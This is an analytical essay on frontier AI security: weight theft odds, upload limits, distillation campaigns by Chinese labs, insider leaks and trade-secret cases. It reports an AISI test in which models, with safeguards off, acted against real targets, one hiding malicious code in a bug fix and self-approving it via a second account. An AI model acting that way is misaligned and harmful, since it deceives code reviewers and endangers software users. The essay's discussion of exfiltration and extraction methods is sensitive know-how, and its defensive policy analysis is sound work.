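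The date Dean predicted for the theft hasn't arrived yet, but most of Dean's predictions for 2026 that can be checked look accurate. Dean expected the leading American company to have SL3 security for its weights by December 2026. According to the security reviews cited by the Financial Times, OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below that level.

Dean predicted that AI would make OpenBrain's research 30% faster by the end of 2025 and twice as fast by the end of 2026. With steady growth, it would be about 1.7 times as fast by August 2026. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic wrote that month that AI had made its research significantly faster but, it believed, not yet twice as fast. The predicted six-month gap to China also fits Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead.

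AI's hacking ability is harder to measure. Extrapolating from competition puzzles, Dean expected AI to solve, by December 2026, half the hacking tasks that take five top professionals five hours. The UK's AI Security Institute has since seen models attempt something closer to a real operation. In July it ran one challenge 122 times with the normal safeguards removed, and in ten of the runs models acted against real targets on the internet, ai.rud.is reports. In the most serious case, a model tried to hide malicious code in a genuine bug fix to an open-source project and used a second account to approve the change, but it had picked the wrong project. Even with that mistake, Dean's prediction doesn't look exaggerated.

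Dean expected China to start merging its AI companies into one national project around the middle of 2026, but this part of the forecast seems to have been wrong. Nothing public suggests that a merger has begun, and the Chinese company Z.ai still seems to be releasing its own models. James reports that Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM 5.2 in July to analyse the attack on its servers, and according to ai.rud.is, the successor, GLM 5.3, was freely available by August. A merger matters because a single national project could immediately run stolen weights on the country's largest stock of chips. Without one, Chinese intelligence would have to pick a company to receive the weights and trust it to keep the theft secret.

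Security at a leading laboratory is about as weak as Dean expected, its models are about as useful for research, and China is about as far behind. These conditions make a theft in 2027 plausible, but Dean's correct predictions about them are little evidence of whether China will attempt one.

### What a poll of security professionals adds

In November 2024 the organisers of another AI security workshop, in Berkeley, asked participants whether a state would "most likely" steal frontier weights from an American company before 2030. Of the 27 who answered, 21 agreed, four were neutral and two disagreed.

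The 78% is the share of people who agreed with the statement, not the chance of theft. Someone could agree whether they put the chance at 55% or 99%. If the chance is spread evenly over the roughly five years covered, a 50% total chance comes to about 13% a year, and a 78% total chance to about 26% a year.

These figures are for a theft from any American company. If four companies were equally likely victims, each would face a chance of roughly 3 to 7% a year. The leader's risk is presumably higher, because a thief wants the best model, unless a weaker competitor is much easier to steal from. A government concerned about the national lead should use the figures for the whole industry, because a theft from any company near the front would reduce that lead.

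Twenty-seven people at a security workshop are too few to support a confident probability. They also answered before AI agents had broken into anything as large as Hugging Face and before the models were worth as much as they are now, so the risk may have risen since. A reasonable starting point is a chance of between one in eight and one in four a year that a state steals a leading American model, but the true figure could easily be half that or double.

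### How upload limits slow a theft

A thief who breaks in through the network has to send the whole file out within whatever limit the company sets on outgoing data. Anthropic already had such limits in May 2025. The time a theft takes is then

$$\text{months needed} = \frac{\text{size of the file}}{\text{data the thief can send out per month}}$$

Dean expected the largest models to grow from about 2 terabytes in late 2024 to 8 by December 2026 and 10 by April 2027. Laboratories don't publish their models' sizes, though Anthropic describes its weights as "multi-terabyte". The table shows how long a thief would need.

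| Size of the file | At 0.5 terabytes a month | At 2.5 terabytes a month | At 5 terabytes a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 terabytes | 4 months | 3.5 weeks | 12 days |
| 8 terabytes | 16 months | 3.2 months | 7 weeks |
| 10 terabytes | 20 months | 4 months | 2 months |

A slow theft gives the company time to notice it. The contractors who got into Mythos Preview had access for about two weeks. In that time, a thief who could send out 2.5 terabytes a month would copy only about 1.2 terabytes of an 8-terabyte model, and an incomplete model is probably worth very little.

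The delay also makes the stolen model less valuable, even if nobody notices the theft. Suppose a rival is six months behind and starts copying an 8-terabyte model on the day the leader finishes it. If the copying takes 3.2 months, the rival gets the model only 2.8 months before it would have matched the model anyway. A limit of about half a megabyte a second would stretch the copying to six months and leave the rival with no gain, provided the limit covers everything the thief can send. Such a limit burdens a laboratory less than moving onto an isolated network would, at least until automated researchers have to send their work out through the same limit.

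*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) points out that the traffic from a language model is predictable and should be mostly text, which also helps the defender. The thief's main advantage is the volume of customers' requests. An upload limit also doesn't stop an insider from walking out with a disk.

The AI 2027 scenario uses upload limits to explain why China steals only one model. After the theft, OpenBrain closes many of the fast connections out of its data centres, with little harm to its research. Its next model is about 10 terabytes, and another theft like the first would take more than three months. The company still can't be sure of stopping a top-priority operation, but American intelligence expects to detect one in advance.

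Greenblatt, who had commented on the scenario before publication, later became less optimistic about these limits, partly because developers seemed to be moving towards smaller models with more reinforcement learning. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) argues that compression also shortens the time a theft takes. Greenblatt now guessed that China would probably have stolen at least one of OpenBrain's next two models as well, which would mean two of the three main models OpenBrain builds before its security becomes really good. One of the scenario's authors agreed that the choice between one theft and more had been a toss-up. They had settled on one partly because it leaves China only two to three months behind, so a second theft would gain China little and would be much harder.

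Upload limits are therefore most useful when models are large and the rival is close behind. If models shrink to 2 terabytes, a limit that used to delay a thief by six months would delay them by six weeks. The company would have to make the limit four times stricter to get the same protection.

### How long the thief's gain lasts

A thief can gain at most the gap between its own best model and the leader's best model, public or not, on the day it gets the stolen model working. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic has trained an exploratory model, Model 2, that is stronger than those it sells and that it doesn't intend to release. Someone who stole Model 2 would gain more than a comparison of public models suggests.

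From then on the gain shrinks. A rival that was six months behind would have built an equally good model itself six months later, so by then the stolen copy no longer gives it anything new. What remains is whatever extra research the rival did with the stolen model's help. If the gap was *G* months and the stolen model makes the thief's research *s* times as fast, the thief matches the stolen model with its own work after *G/s* months, and

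$$\text{lasting gain} = G - \frac{G}{s}$$

For a gap of six months this gives:

| Thief's research speed with the stolen model | Thief's own work matches the stolen model after | Lasting gain |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 6 months | None |
| 10% faster | 5.5 months | 0.5 months |
| 50% faster | 4 months | 2 months |
| Twice as fast | 3 months | 3 months |
| Five times as fast | 1.2 months | 4.8 months |

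The formula compares the thief's research speed using the stolen model with its speed using its own models, which also help. On Dean's figures for December 2026, AI makes OpenBrain's research twice as fast as it would be unaided, and the Chinese project's 1.5 times as fast. A theft at that point would therefore speed up the thief by about a third at most, and the lasting gain would be a month and a half out of six. By April 2027, after the theft, Dean puts the Chinese project at four times the unaided speed. That is perhaps double what it would have managed alone, which gives a lasting gain of three months under the formula. China would then be three months behind instead of six, close to the two to three months intended in the scenario.

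The formula understates the gain if the thief can train the stolen model further instead of building its own equivalent. At best, the thief would then keep all six months. How often this would work depends on how well the thief understands the model, and a rival with its own methods might find someone else's model awkward to build on.

Limited chips reduce the gain from theft, because the thief has to divide them between running the stolen model and training new ones. Under the rough formula for research speed fitted to AI Lab Watch's estimate, research speeds up by 39% if the stolen model doubles what the thief's researchers get done and running it takes no extra chips. If running it takes a fifth of the thief's chips away from experiments and training, the speed-up falls to 24%, and the lasting gain on a six-month gap falls from 1.7 months to 1.2. If it takes half the chips, research is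 about 3% slower than before the theft, so a sensible thief would run only as many copies as speed up its research. Ord's point that a thief still has to pay for inference therefore applies to research as well as to serving customers.

In Dean's forecast the thief, a Chinese project, falls behind again even though its research gets much faster. In April 2027 OpenBrain's research runs at 5 times the unaided speed and the Chinese project's at 4 times. By August the multiples are 25 and 10, and by December 1,000 and 200. Some of the difference comes from American cyberattacks, which by December are slowing the Chinese project by 40%. The Chinese project also has to build its next models itself, while OpenBrain already has better models than the one it lost.

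### Whether a theft could erase years of lead

If American companies are 6 to 12 months ahead of China, a Chinese theft can erase that lead, plus some extra if the stolen model is well ahead of anything public. American companies are a few months apart, so a theft by one from another can erase a few months. People who want more security sometimes warn that one theft could wipe out years of advantage, but current gaps don't support this for the rivals that matter most. Aschenbrenner's fear of losing a lead of years made sense in 2024 only because he expected the American laboratories to have one.

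A country with no leading laboratory could certainly not have built the model itself for years, but it can already download a good Chinese model for free, so a theft would gain it only the difference in capability between the two. The blog ai.rud.is even rates GLM 5.3 about as capable as Mythos 5, though this is one blogger's opinion and probably generous. A country without many chips or engineers can't use the stolen weights to threaten the leader's position, although it may be able to do a lot of harm with them.

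The warning could come true later, if AI speeds up the leader's research far more than its rivals'. Suppose the leader's models make its research 25 times as fast as without AI, while a rival's weaker models only double the rival's speed. In one month the leader then does 25 months' worth of unaided research, which would take the rival more than a year to repeat. After three months, the leader has added almost three years to its lead. The real figure would be lower, because the rival's models would improve as it worked to catch up, but a theft at that point could still erase a lead of years and give the rival the model it needs to keep up.

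A laboratory that secures its weights in 2028 rather than 2027 may do so after the theft that matters most. In the January 2025 poll, the ten participants gave only a 33% chance that, if the US government learned that China had stolen a model with very strong hacking skills, it would act urgently enough to bring security up to SL5 within six months. If reaching SL5 took 12 months and the leading laboratory finished a new model every four months, three more models would be exposed to theft in the meantime.

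## How much capability passes through distillation

If a company sells access to a model, a rival can distil it by training its own model on the answers. In 2026, American companies and security agencies accused Chinese laboratories of doing this on a very large scale. If distillation already gives those laboratories most of a released model's abilities, stealing its weights adds little.

### From a question to a better model

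The rival collects a large set of questions, such as programming tasks. It sends them to the stronger model, the teacher, saves the answers and throws out the bad ones. It then trains its own model, the student, to predict each answer one token at a time, which shifts the student's weights towards producing similar text.

In the original form of distillation, the student also learned the probability that the teacher assigned to every other possible token, which contains far more information than the text alone. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI explains in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (Interconnects) that companies selling access to their models generally hide those probabilities, so outsiders have only the text.

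AI companies routinely distil their own flagship models into cheaper versions. *Issue Brief* (2026), from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, distinguishes this authorised use from "adversarial distillation" and warns that an adversarial copy may lack the original's safety measures. The policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) said in Senate testimony that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic treat such copying by Chinese competitors as a breach of their terms of service.

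*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes laboratories using a teacher model not only to supply answers but also to write out its reasoning, clean their training data and grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. Good examples also make reinforcement learning work better. A student that fails every problem in a set learns nothing by trial and error, because no attempt earns a reward. If the teacher's examples enable it to solve one problem in twenty, it can learn from those successes.

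### Why some abilities pass more easily than others

*The Distillation Game* (2026) tested how much a small student model gains from training on a stronger model's worked solutions. The student was Llama-3.2-3B, a free model with three billion weights. One version trained only on questions and their final answers, while others trained on solutions written by commercial models. The table gives the share of problems each version solved.

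| What the student trained on | School word problems (GSM8K) | Competition problems (MATH) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and final answers | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Gemini's worked solutions | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Claude's worked solutions | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| GPT's worked solutions | 54.8% | 14.8% |

The worked solutions greatly improved the student's score on school problems but added only one to five percentage points on competition problems. Some of the gain on school problems may come from learning to lay out an answer properly, since the student solved almost nothing before training. This student apparently couldn't make much use of the copied reasoning on harder problems.

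A larger student model retains more of its teacher's capability. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares versions of Alibaba's Qwen models trained on answers from DeepSeek's R1. R1 scored 97.3% on MATH and 71.5% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. A student with 32 billion weights scored 94.3% and 62.1%. A student with 1.5 billion scored 83.9% on MATH but only 33.8% on GPQA, where guessing would score about 25%. Methods for solving familiar kinds of problem seem to fit into a small model much better than broad scientific knowledge does.

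The ability to do long tasks is harder to pass on through distillation than the ability to do short ones. To work for hours on unfamiliar software, a model has to recover from its own mistakes, and another model's successful attempts don't contain those mistakes. A researcher at Zyphra, an AI company that itself distils from other models, writes in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point, and that the big improvements come from reinforcement learning. A rival has to do the reinforcement learning itself, with its own chips.

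Distillation helps most when a laboratory enters a field where it has little data. Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* uses the example of a physics test on which American laboratories are far ahead. A rival could collect some physics problems, get a leading model to answer them, and use the answers for a first round of training. Lambert thinks "a ton of work" would remain before the rival had a model as good as the leading Chinese ones.

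A White House memo of April 2026 said that distilled models don't match the original's full performance but can appear comparable "on select benchmarks". Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this is no longer always true, citing the hacking skills of Z.ai's GLM 5.1. A student model can outperform its teacher because it also learns from other data and from its own practice. Lambert recalls that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Opus, partly because Anthropic had distilled it well from Opus.

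### What the American agencies say

In September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They say the companies hid their identities by using false accounts and intermediaries.

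The agencies also make two claims that matter more for lead. They call distillation the "core" of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement", and say it significantly shortens development times. As evidence that it is the core, they cite the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but a company can ask millions of questions and still get most of its progress from elsewhere. In the advisory's summary, they don't estimate how many months distillation saves.

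The most specific part of the advisory lists the American models each company used, and some entries are odd. The agencies write that DeepSeek trained R1 and V3 on data it took between late 2024 and mid-2025 from models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. R1 came out in January 2025, before GPT-5 in August and Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have meant later updates of DeepSeek's models, but Sonnet 4.5 came out after the period they give. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download.

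The advisory also says that Moonshot took significant data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which it released on 16 July 2026. CTV News' *As AI grows more powerful a US China feud threatens safety efforts* reports that US officials had already made this accusation publicly and that the Treasury secretary threatened sanctions. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on Kimi K3, given the dates. Both claims could be right if Moonshot collected the data too late to use much of it, but the agencies published nothing that would settle the question.

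### What the laboratories counted

The claim about scale has better support, because Anthropic has published counts. In February, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign, with more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. The accusation came from a letter by Anthropic, reported in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026). Both counts are Anthropic's own and cover what it judged to be distillation, but some of the traffic may have been ordinary work. The agencies say MiniMax also used Claude to write software for internal use.

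The number of exchanges says little until it is converted into training data. Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives these totals:

| Company | Exchanges Anthropic reported | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5–4 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130–325 billion |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 290–720 billion |

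For comparison, Lambert's team fine-tuned its Olmo 3 model on about 20 billion tokens of example answers. MiniMax and Alibaba could therefore have collected many times what such a dataset needs, and Lambert thinks the amounts taken by Moonshot and MiniMax together could meaningfully improve a model. DeepSeek's share is tiny, less than the 6.4 billion tokens that CNAS gives for R1's fine-tuning data, and Lambert expects it to have had a negligible effect. CNAS writes that an equal share of the first three companies' total would exceed R1's fine-tuning data "by orders of magnitude", but the shares were far from equal.

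Google and OpenAI have published less detail. According to CNAS, Google found over 100,000 prompts in one campaign to extract its models' reasoning, and OpenAI has described the methods as a "maturing ecosystem". All these counts leave out whatever the companies failed to detect.

China's Commerce Ministry rejected the accusation about Kimi K3. In CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation with commentary from Georgetown University, the ministry denies that Chinese companies distilled American models and argues that distillation is common in both countries. CTech reports that the ministry said the American threats had no factual or legal basis and promised "all necessary measures" if they harmed Chinese interests. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai presents the American campaign as a new round of technology controls. But CNAS quotes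 Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan, as saying that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts".

### How many months it is worth

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank, published a report on distillation in October 2026. Its online companion, *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, uses Epoch AI's index of model capability to show the gap between US and Chinese models shrinking from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when R1 came out. SCSP doesn't convert this into months saved by distillation. It says convergence "does not establish causation", because benchmark scores can't separate the effects of distillation from those of good engineering.

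A proper measurement would require a laboratory to train the same model twice, once with the teacher's answers and once without. Outsiders don't have the Chinese companies' models or data, and CNAS estimates that such training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. CNAS argues instead that if distillation weren't worthwhile for these firms, "it would be a remarkable strategic error". That is a good reason to think distillation is worth more than the companies spend on it, but it doesn't show whether distillation saves them two weeks or a year.

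Epoch AI's article comes closest to quantifying how much distillation helps. For a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power, Epoch tentatively guesses that distillation cuts the computing power needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold. The reduction varied widely between individual tests. Training on R1's answers cut the computing power Qwen models needed several-fold on GPQA, but by orders of magnitude on MATH. Over a wider range of tests, Olmo 3 beat comparable open models with a sixth of the training tokens, though distillation was only part of its method.

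A saving in computing power can be turned into time. If effective computing power grows fifteenfold a year, the rate for leading models up to 2023, then a saving by a factor of *k* is worth

$$\text{months saved} = 12 \times \frac{\ln k}{\ln 15}$$

A threefold saving then shortens a laboratory's lag by about five months, and a fivefold saving by about seven. A laboratory with a tenth of the leader's chips and equally good methods would normally trail by about ten months, so distillation would cut its lag to between three and five months.

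These figures are probably too high for current models, because distillation saves much less of the compute used for reinforcement learning. Suppose reinforcement learning takes half of a model's training compute and distillation saves none of it. A threefold saving on the other half then reduces the total by only a third, which is worth less than two months. Lambert thinks the effect of distillation is shrinking for this reason and doubts that anyone could easily measure it as a time gap.

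Epoch AI's estimate may miss some benefits of distillation. Wildeford argues in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that distillation also gives a rival a better starting point for its later models. Other Chinese companies can then distil from that rival's model, often without deception because its weights are public. American chips also generate the answers the rival trains on, so it can use its own chips for other work.

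A laboratory that loses access to a teacher model does not lose the whole saving, since it can pay people to write examples. The Zyphra researcher thinks China has plenty of experts who could do this, and that its laboratories distil because it is much cheaper and easier. CNAS sees the weakness of China's expert-data industry as a sign that the laboratories depend on distillation. Both could be true for a year or two, until Chinese companies built up that industry.

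It seems reasonable to guess that distillation saves two to five months for a laboratory with far fewer chips than the leader, but no experiment on a frontier model supports this estimate. The saving could be larger for a new skill that the leader has just demonstrated.

### Whether tighter access has widened the gap

American companies were already restricting access before the advisory. Anthropic stopped serving companies with majority-Chinese ownership anywhere in the world in September 2025, according to its head of national security (Chhabra, in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, 2025). But a House committee found in April 2026 that Chinese users had kept their access through intermediaries after the laboratories tightened controls, according to ASIS International. On 23 April the White House accused mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns"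 (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). Alibaba's alleged campaign, the largest Anthropic knew of, had begun the day before and continued for another six weeks.

So far the gap hasn't grown. In the SCSP's figures it was about 9 index points in November 2025, but only 5 between Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed by an average of four months from January 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates that the best of them on 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. These last two measurements use different scores, so the one-month difference may mean nothing, and there is no sign in either that tighter access has worked.

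It may be too early to see an effect from the measures that followed the September advisory. A laboratory can store the answers it has collected and train on them for months after losing access, so any effect was unlikely to show by December. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that Chinese models may fall as much as nine months behind because of both chip controls and the crackdown on distillation. If distillation narrows the gap by two to five months and the restrictions stopped it completely, the present gap of about three months would grow to between five and eight.

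Chip controls could widen the gap by just as much, but analysts might be able to tell the two causes apart by comparing types of task. If Chinese models fall behind mainly on skills that American models have only recently acquired, lost access to teacher models is a likely explanation. A shortage of chips should slow them more evenly across skills.

### What is left for a thief

A rival that can distill a released model gains less by stealing it, but would still learn more from the weights than from the service. With the weights, the rival can see every token probability and all the hidden reasoning, and nobody can cut it off or feed it misleading answers. It could also use the stolen model to grade its own model's attempts throughout reinforcement learning. Lambert says laboratories can't afford to use Fable 5 that way through the paid service.

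Full access to a strong teacher doesn't guarantee a good student, though. *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tested a method in which the student writes an answer and the teacher scores it token by token. When stronger but less similar models took over as teachers, the student did worse on a set of computer science problems. In one run it wrote longer and longer reasoning until about 72% of its attempts hit the length limit. According to *Ministral 3* (2026), the French company Mistral trained its own small models and got worse results from a much stronger teacher than from a weaker one in pretraining, but better results in the later stages. A thief might therefore gain less than expected from using stolen weights as a teacher, although running the stolen model directly avoids this problem.

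Outsiders can't query an unreleased model, so its weights keep nearly their full value to a thief. A rival can still get closer to that model's abilities by using the leader's public models. Anthropic told lawmakers that Alibaba's campaign would help China reach the abilities of Mythos Preview, which only selected customers could use. Alibaba presumably learned from weaker Claude models, but this could still reduce the work needed to match Mythos Preview.

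Distillation also affects how much lead the leader loses by adopting strict security. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides Chinese progress into what comes from China's own chips, talent and data and what comes from the United States, to examine how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. A rival that depends on American models would slow down too, because those models would improve more slowly. If security slows the leader's research by 10%, the leader loses 1.2 months a year against a fully independent rival. If half the rival's progress comes from the leader's models, the rival slows by about 5%, and the leader loses 0.6 months a year.

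Stopping distillation would lengthen the American lead, but a slowdown in American research would then reduce that lead by more over time. A rival cut off from American models would have to rely on its own research, which an American slowdown doesn't affect.

### Limits on customers

To stop distillation, a company has to restrict the service it sells, and the burden falls mainly on customers and sales.

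Hiding a model's reasoning is one of the easier ways to limit distillation. *The Distillation Game* found that a student model learns less from summaries of the reasoning than from the full text, and generally less still from answers alone. But the student still learns something from summaries, and honest customers lose a way to check how the model reached its answer.

Companies can also try to identify the distillers, but this is difficult when a campaign spreads its questions over thousands of accounts. Alibaba's alleged 28.8 million exchanges average about 26 per account per day, no more than a busy programmer might send. The agencies recommend looking for patterns across accounts, sharing information between companies, and subtly changing the answers that suspected distillers receive. If a company with a million paying accounts wrongly suspected one in a thousand, it would give 1,000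 honest customers worse answers without telling them.

Many customers also reach models through cloud companies, which see traffic that the developer may not. CNAS notes that Amazon's cloud service promises not to share users' questions and answers with the models' developers. Catching more distillers there could mean weakening that privacy promise, which attracts business customers. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants a response to distillation but warns that careless rules could damage the wider AI industry. American developers such as Zyphra also use distillation.

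Lost sales can eventually slow research too, because they leave less money for chips. If stricter checks reduced a company's revenue by 5% and it therefore bought 5% fewer chips, the rough formula for research speed gives a slowdown of about 2.6%, or ten days a year. That would be a small loss if the checks prevented distillation worth two to five months. But Lambert thinks fully preventing distillation is almost impossible while the best models are on general sale, and expects no leading laboratory to withdraw them from outside developers for long. Lambert thinks restricting chip sales would have far more effect, and Chhabra also told the Senate that chips matter most.

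## What leaks through staff and conversation

A rival can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, but distillation doesn't reveal how the leader will build its next model. The leader's researchers have that knowledge, and they can spread it when they talk to colleagues, go to conferences or change jobs. A laboratory can lose much of this know-how even if its weights are secure.

### Small enough to remember

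In the AI 2027 security forecast, Dean imagines ranking everything a leading laboratory learns in a month by how useful it is. He takes the top 10 kilobytes of plain text, about 1,700 words, and counts a spy as successful if they get a tenth of it. A cap on outgoing data low enough to make copying a two-terabyte weight file take a year would let all 10 kilobytes out in less than a fifth of a second. A spy may not need a network, since Dean thinks employees can probably reproduce the secrets from memory.

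Some know-how is much bulkier. A complete custom training system can run to tens of thousands of lines of code, which nobody memorises. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend. Participants in their RAND study thought even the central idea of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

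The number of people who know the secrets matters as much as their size. Dean estimates that about 1,000 employees of the leading American company had broad access to them at first, and expected about 2,000 through 2026. The scenario then cuts this to 200 during 2027 and to about 100 by the end of that year. Dean assumes that 0.5% of these people are spies or under coercion, roughly the rate among the most important staff of the Manhattan Project, and that the share rises to 1% in 2026. That would mean about 20 compromised employees in 2026. If each person is equally likely to be compromised, the chance that a group includes at least one is:

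| People with broad access | If 0.5% are compromised | If 1% are compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 200 | 63% | 87% |
| 100 | 39% | 63% |
| 10 | 5% | 10% |

Ten people can't run a frontier laboratory, and Dean's company gets down to 100 people only because AI has taken over most of the research. The spy rate is a guess based on one wartime project, but even at half that rate, a laboratory of today's size should assume that someone is passing on its ideas.

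### Watching, listening and asking

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 to find out how such ideas get out. Ten experts attended, another ten contributed in their own time, and the team interviewed eight experts at greater length. The experts judged which attack methods each of RAND's five classes of attacker could use, and how well various defences would work. The team compared the two sets of answers to find where its draft security levels were too weak or too strict.

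The study lists 44 attack routes, 38 of them taken from RAND's earlier work on weights. Five of the six new routes consist of watching, listening or talking to people. A spy might read a screen over someone's shoulder or draw a researcher into a friendly technical conversation at a conference. The sixth is to plant data that later makes a company's model leak its secrets.

Participants rated the human routes as highly feasible for every class of attacker, even amateurs with a budget of $1,000. Many of these routes need no technical skill, because they rely on a careless employee or a former employee who doesn't realise something is secret. Dean suggests that a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might be enough.

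These ratings are expert opinions, and nobody tested them by trying to steal anything. The participants were mostly security specialists, with only one expert in AI research, so their views on what spies can do deserve more weight than their views on how much researchers would lose by guarding against spies.

### What has reached the courts

The best-documented theft by an AI company's employee is Linwei Ding's. Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, copied thousands of pages about the systems Google uses to train its models, including hardware blueprints. In 2023 he founded a Chinese company, Zhisuan, that proposed to train large models. Prosecutors said documents showed plans to replicate and upgrade Google's computing platform for China (Business Today, 2026).

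In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets (Department of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*). In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions, finding that prosecutors had not tied the people Ding worked with in China to the Chinese state (MLex, 2026, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*). The theft convictions stood, although the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). Ding received a prison sentence of one day less than a year and must pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He is appealing. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities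 connected with him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

Google probably lost little of its lead to Ding. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026) reports that his lawyer told the jury that for months he "apparently intended to do stuff that he never actually did". But the case shows that one engineer could take thousands of pages out of a large and experienced company, and guarding the weights would not have stopped him.

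Disputes between American companies are often about whether any theft happened. Elon Musk's company xAI accused OpenAI of seeking secrets about xAI's Grok 4 model while recruiting Xuechen Li, an xAI engineer who gave OpenAI a presentation during the process. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026, finding that xAI had alleged no facts to show that OpenAI induced anyone to steal secrets or that former xAI staff used stolen secrets at OpenAI (Brittain 2026, *Judge Dismisses xAI Trade-Secrets Suit Against Rival OpenAI for Now*).

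In June Lin dismissed a revised version of xAI's case for good, writing that a ruling for xAI could expose employers to liability "any time they inquire about a candidate’s past work". OpenAI says Li never worked there and that it never acquired xAI's secrets. The Next Web's *Musk’s trade secret case against OpenAI is dead* (2026) reports that Li denies wrongdoing and that xAI's separate suit against the engineer was still active at the time.

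Theft is still illegal under the ruling, but the ruling does little to protect a laboratory from what its staff say in job interviews. A rival can learn something useful even from a candidate it doesn't hire.

Apple is also suing OpenAI over consumer hardware secrets. It now says that at least 11 more former employees kept or used its information when they moved (Law360, *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*). OpenAI countersued in November (Hines, 2026, *OpenAI fires back at Apple with trade secrets countersuit*). The case is unresolved and isn't about AI models, but it suggests how hard it is to separate employees' skills from their former employer's property when many people move at once.

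AI companies increasingly turn to trade secret suits because they have few other legal protections for their technology, according to lawyers in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*. Lawsuits may discourage people from copying files, but they can't make a rival forget an idea, and they are too slow to protect a lead measured in months. Nearly a year passed between the release of Grok 4 and the final ruling on its alleged secrets.

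### Moves between American laboratories

Most people who take know-how to a rival do so legally, by changing jobs. The venture capital firm SignalFire found in 2025 that Anthropic had kept 80% of the employees it hired over the previous two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI (Fortune, 2025). Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse, and almost 11 times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse.

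DeepMind hired about two researchers or advanced engineers for each one who left in the third quarter of 2026, down from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023, according to the data company Zeki (Fortune (2026)). Slower hiring would also lower that ratio, so the drop doesn't by itself show that more people are leaving.

Nobody seems to have measured how quickly a secret technique spreads this way, but a rough estimate is possible. If 1,000 people know a laboratory's main methods, a tenth of them leave each year, and a third of those join a direct competitor, then about 33 people make that move each year, or one every 11 days. Some will honour their confidentiality agreements, and others will know only a small part of the methods. Even so, a technique that the whole research staff uses is unlikely to stay secret from American competitors for long.

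These moves reduce one company's lead over another, but they hardly affect the American lead over China. They may even lengthen it if a good method reaches a second American laboratory that has the chips to use it.

### Moves to China

Far fewer researchers seem to move from American institutions to Chinese ones. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) followed 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions and ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, according to Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US*.

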